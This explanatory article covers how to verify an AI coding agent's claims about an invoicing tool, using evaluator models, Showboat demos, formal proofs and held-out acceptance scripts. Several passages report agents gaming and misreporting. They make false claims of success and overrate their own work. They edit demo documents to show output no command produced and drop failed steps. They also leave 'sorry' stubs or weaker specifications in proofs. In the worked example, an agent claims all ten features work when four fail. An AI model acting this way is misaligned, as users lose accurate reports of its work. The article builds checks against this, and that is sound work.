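False claims were much rarer in the telephone tasks, at 3% of failures. There, the simulated customer could check whether the service worked. This fits the idea that an independent check discourages false claims, but Advani points out that this was the only such setting and had just 15 cases.

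### A second model that uses the program

A model that decides whether work passes a check is more useful when it can operate the software itself. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

The harness that built the video game program in Anthropic's March 2026 post has an evaluator of this kind. According to InfoQ (2026), it navigates the running application with Playwright, a browser automation tool. Anthropic separated the evaluator from the building agent because agents often overrate their own work, and gave it scored examples to make its scoring more consistent. A summary by yx-yan adds that the evaluator also tests the program's APIs and checks the database. Each criterion has a minimum score, and work that falls below any of these minimums is sent back.

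For the invoicing tool, such an evaluator could press "Send" and open the test mailbox. If the right message is there, the running program has sent an e-mail correctly at least once. The evaluator can also try actions that no test covers, such as pressing "Send" twice.

This check is expensive. *The Engineer Who Made Claude Build a DAW in 4 Hours* (Reliable Data Engineering, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's comparison, the single agent cost $9 and the full harness cost $200, though the $200 also covers planning and building.

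Evaluators can also be too lenient, as Anthropic's early versions were, or too strict. In its advice on Claude Code, Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and that addressing them all leads to needless code. It recommends asking the reviewer to report only gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

When an evaluator reports a pass, that report is still a model's output, so its screenshots and the contents of the mailbox are worth keeping. When it finds a fault, someone can write an ordinary test for it, which takes almost no effort to repeat and gives the same result each time.

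### Documents built from recorded output

Willison (2026), in *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built*, describes a small tool for cases where a person wants to see the evidence. With Showboat, an agent builds a document step by step. It adds an explanation with `showboat note` and runs a command with `showboat exec`. Showboat itself carries out the command and puts the output directly below it, so the agent doesn't have to copy anything. For the invoicing tool, the agent could call:

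```bash
showboat init demo.md "PDF export"
showboat note demo.md "Export the test invoice and read its total."
showboat exec demo.md bash "invoice export --id 1042 --format pdf"
showboat exec demo.md bash "pdftotext invoice-1042.pdf - | grep Total"
```

The document then shows what the program printed when it ran. Showboat can also include screenshots, and Willison's companion tool Rodney lets the agent operate a browser to take them. He later added a way to record videos, described in *Have your agent record video demos of its work with shot-scraper video*.

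The setup is one sentence in the prompt, and a short demonstration takes a few minutes to read. But the agent chooses what to demonstrate. It can show an invoice in euros and leave out the discounted one in dollars. It can also remove its latest entry with `showboat pop`, which is meant for steps that go wrong, so the document may omit failed attempts.

Willison has seen agents cheat by editing the document directly, which can leave output in it that no command produced. `showboat verify` reruns the document's commands and reports differences in their output, though he isn't entirely convinced by its design. Output that contains the current time, for example, would differ on every run. If someone other than the agent runs `verify` on a clean machine, it would still expose most invented results.

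### What a formal proof leaves open

A formal proof can cover every input, while tests try only some. Someone first writes a formal specification, which states in mathematical terms what the code must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a proof checker verifies each step. The checker rejects invalid steps, so the proof's author doesn't have to be reliable.

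In the invoicing tool, the rule for discounts and tax gives this total *T* for a net amount of *n* euros:

- *T*(*n*) = 1.2*n* if *n* is below 1,000
- *T*(*n*) = 0.9 × 1.2*n* = 1.08*n* if *n* is 1,000 or more

A proof could show that the code follows this rule for every possible amount, but not that the rule is sensible. An invoice for 999 euros comes to 1,198.80 euros, while one for 1,000 euros comes to 1,080, so a customer can pay less by ordering more. If the specification also required that a larger order never costs less, no code could meet both conditions. Trying to prove that the code does would reveal the conflict, but only the user can decide which condition to drop.

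A specification can also be too weak. "For every invoice, the send function returns 'sent'" is precise, but the original e-mail stub provably satisfies it. A better version would require the function to hand the mail server one message for the customer's accounts department. Even this version assumes that the mail server delivers the message and that the address on file is correct.

Proofs can contain stubs too. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. A check has to reject files that contain `sorry` or unproven assumptions that the agent has added. It also has to confirm that the agent hasn't replaced the specification with an easier one.

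Checking a proof often takes little machine time. Most of the effort goes into writing the specification and structuring the program so that a proof is possible. This effort can be worthwhile for a short piece of code that moves money, but rarely for the layout of an invoice.

### A full acceptance check for the invoicing tool

Suppose an agent has spent several sessions on the invoicing tool and now reports, "All ten features work." The user prepares a fresh machine with a test mailbox and ten acceptance scripts that the agent has never been able to read. Each script operates the program through its buttons and menus, then checks for the expected effect. It returns 0 if the feature works, 1 if it doesn't, and 3 if it couldn't carry out the check.

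The user begins with the commit that the agent named:

```bash
git clone /srv/git/invoice.git check
cd check
git checkout 3f9c2d8
./install.sh && ./build.sh && ./run-tests.sh
```

The program installs and builds, but the tests stop because a library for writing PDFs is missing. The agent had installed it on its own machine but never listed it as a dependency. The agent adds the library in a new commit, b41d0e7, and the user starts again on another fresh machine. This time all the commands return 0, and 61 tests pass. The user then runs the acceptance scripts.

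| Feature | Command | Exit code and result | Final status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating invoices | `accept/create.sh` | 0. The new invoice is still there after a restart. | Accepted |
| Tax and discounts | `accept/totals.sh` | 0. Net amounts of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 euros give 600, 1,080 and 2,160. | Accepted |
| Customer records | `accept/customers.sh` | 0. A changed address appears on the next invoice. | Accepted |
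| Invoice search | `accept/search.sh` | 0. It finds the test invoice by number and by customer. | Accepted |
| PDF export | `accept/pdf.sh` | 0. The PDF opens and shows the correct total. | Accepted |
| E-mail | `accept/email.sh` | 1. One message arrived, but at the customer's main contact instead of the accounts department. | Rejected |
| Payment reminders | `accept/reminders.sh` | 1. The reminder went to the main contact too. | Rejected |
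| Currency conversion | `accept/currency.sh` | 1. An ordinary dollar invoice is correct, but a discounted one shows the full price. | Rejected |
| Recurring invoices | `accept/recurring.sh` | 1. The code exists, but no menu leads to it. | Rejected |
| Bank import | `accept/bank.sh` | 3. The bank's test service refused the connection. | Unchecked |

The user can now say that five features of commit b41d0e7 work in these tests, four don't, and nobody has been able to check bank import. The 61 tests couldn't find the wrong recipient because they contained the same mistake as the code. Payment reminders use the same e-mail function, so one repair may fix both.

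After any repair, the user has to run all the scripts again on the new commit, not just the four that failed. To keep the scripts useful as held-out tests, the user should tell the agent which requirements failed but not share the error messages. Writing ten scripts might take a day or two, and running them takes minutes.

### Gates for a prototype and for a payment system

How many of these gates are worth setting up depends on what a missed fault would cost and who would bear it.

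| Gate | Prototype used by its developer | Payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to build and test | Yes | Yes |
| Stop hook | If quick tests already exist | Yes, with quick tests |
| Clean-machine build | Before someone else installs it | For every commit, and required for a merge |
| Second model that uses the program | One tour of the main screens, if at all | Yes, to look for faults, but without the power to approve a release |
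| Recorded demonstration | Yes, often in place of written tests | With each change, for the human reviewer |
| Held-out acceptance scripts | One or two for the main feature | For every requirement, including failed and repeated payments |
| Formal proof | No | For a few central rules |

Someone who tries a prototype sees most faults immediately and can ask the agent to fix them. The main precaution is to keep the prototype away from real customers, for instance by letting it send email only to the test mailbox.

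A payment system also needs checks for weaknesses that ordinary use doesn't reveal. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs in which agents based on GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, repaired code from two collections of security problems. In the confirmed silent failures, agents had left out a necessary protection, built it incompletely or added a new weakness, and neither the tests nor a model acting as reviewer had exposed the problem. The study selected cases that both had missed, so it doesn't show how often reviewers catch such problems. These failures are still a good reason to have a security specialist examine the code and attack the running system.

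The acceptance scripts should also create faults on purpose. For example, they can drop the bank's reply after it carries out a payment, since a program that simply tries again would charge the customer twice. A formal proof could show that the program never sends two different payment requests for one invoice, but it would still have to assume that the bank ignores repeats of the same request. After the release, the operator can start with a few small payments and compare the program's records with the bank statement every day, which could reveal a double charge that the earlier checks missed.
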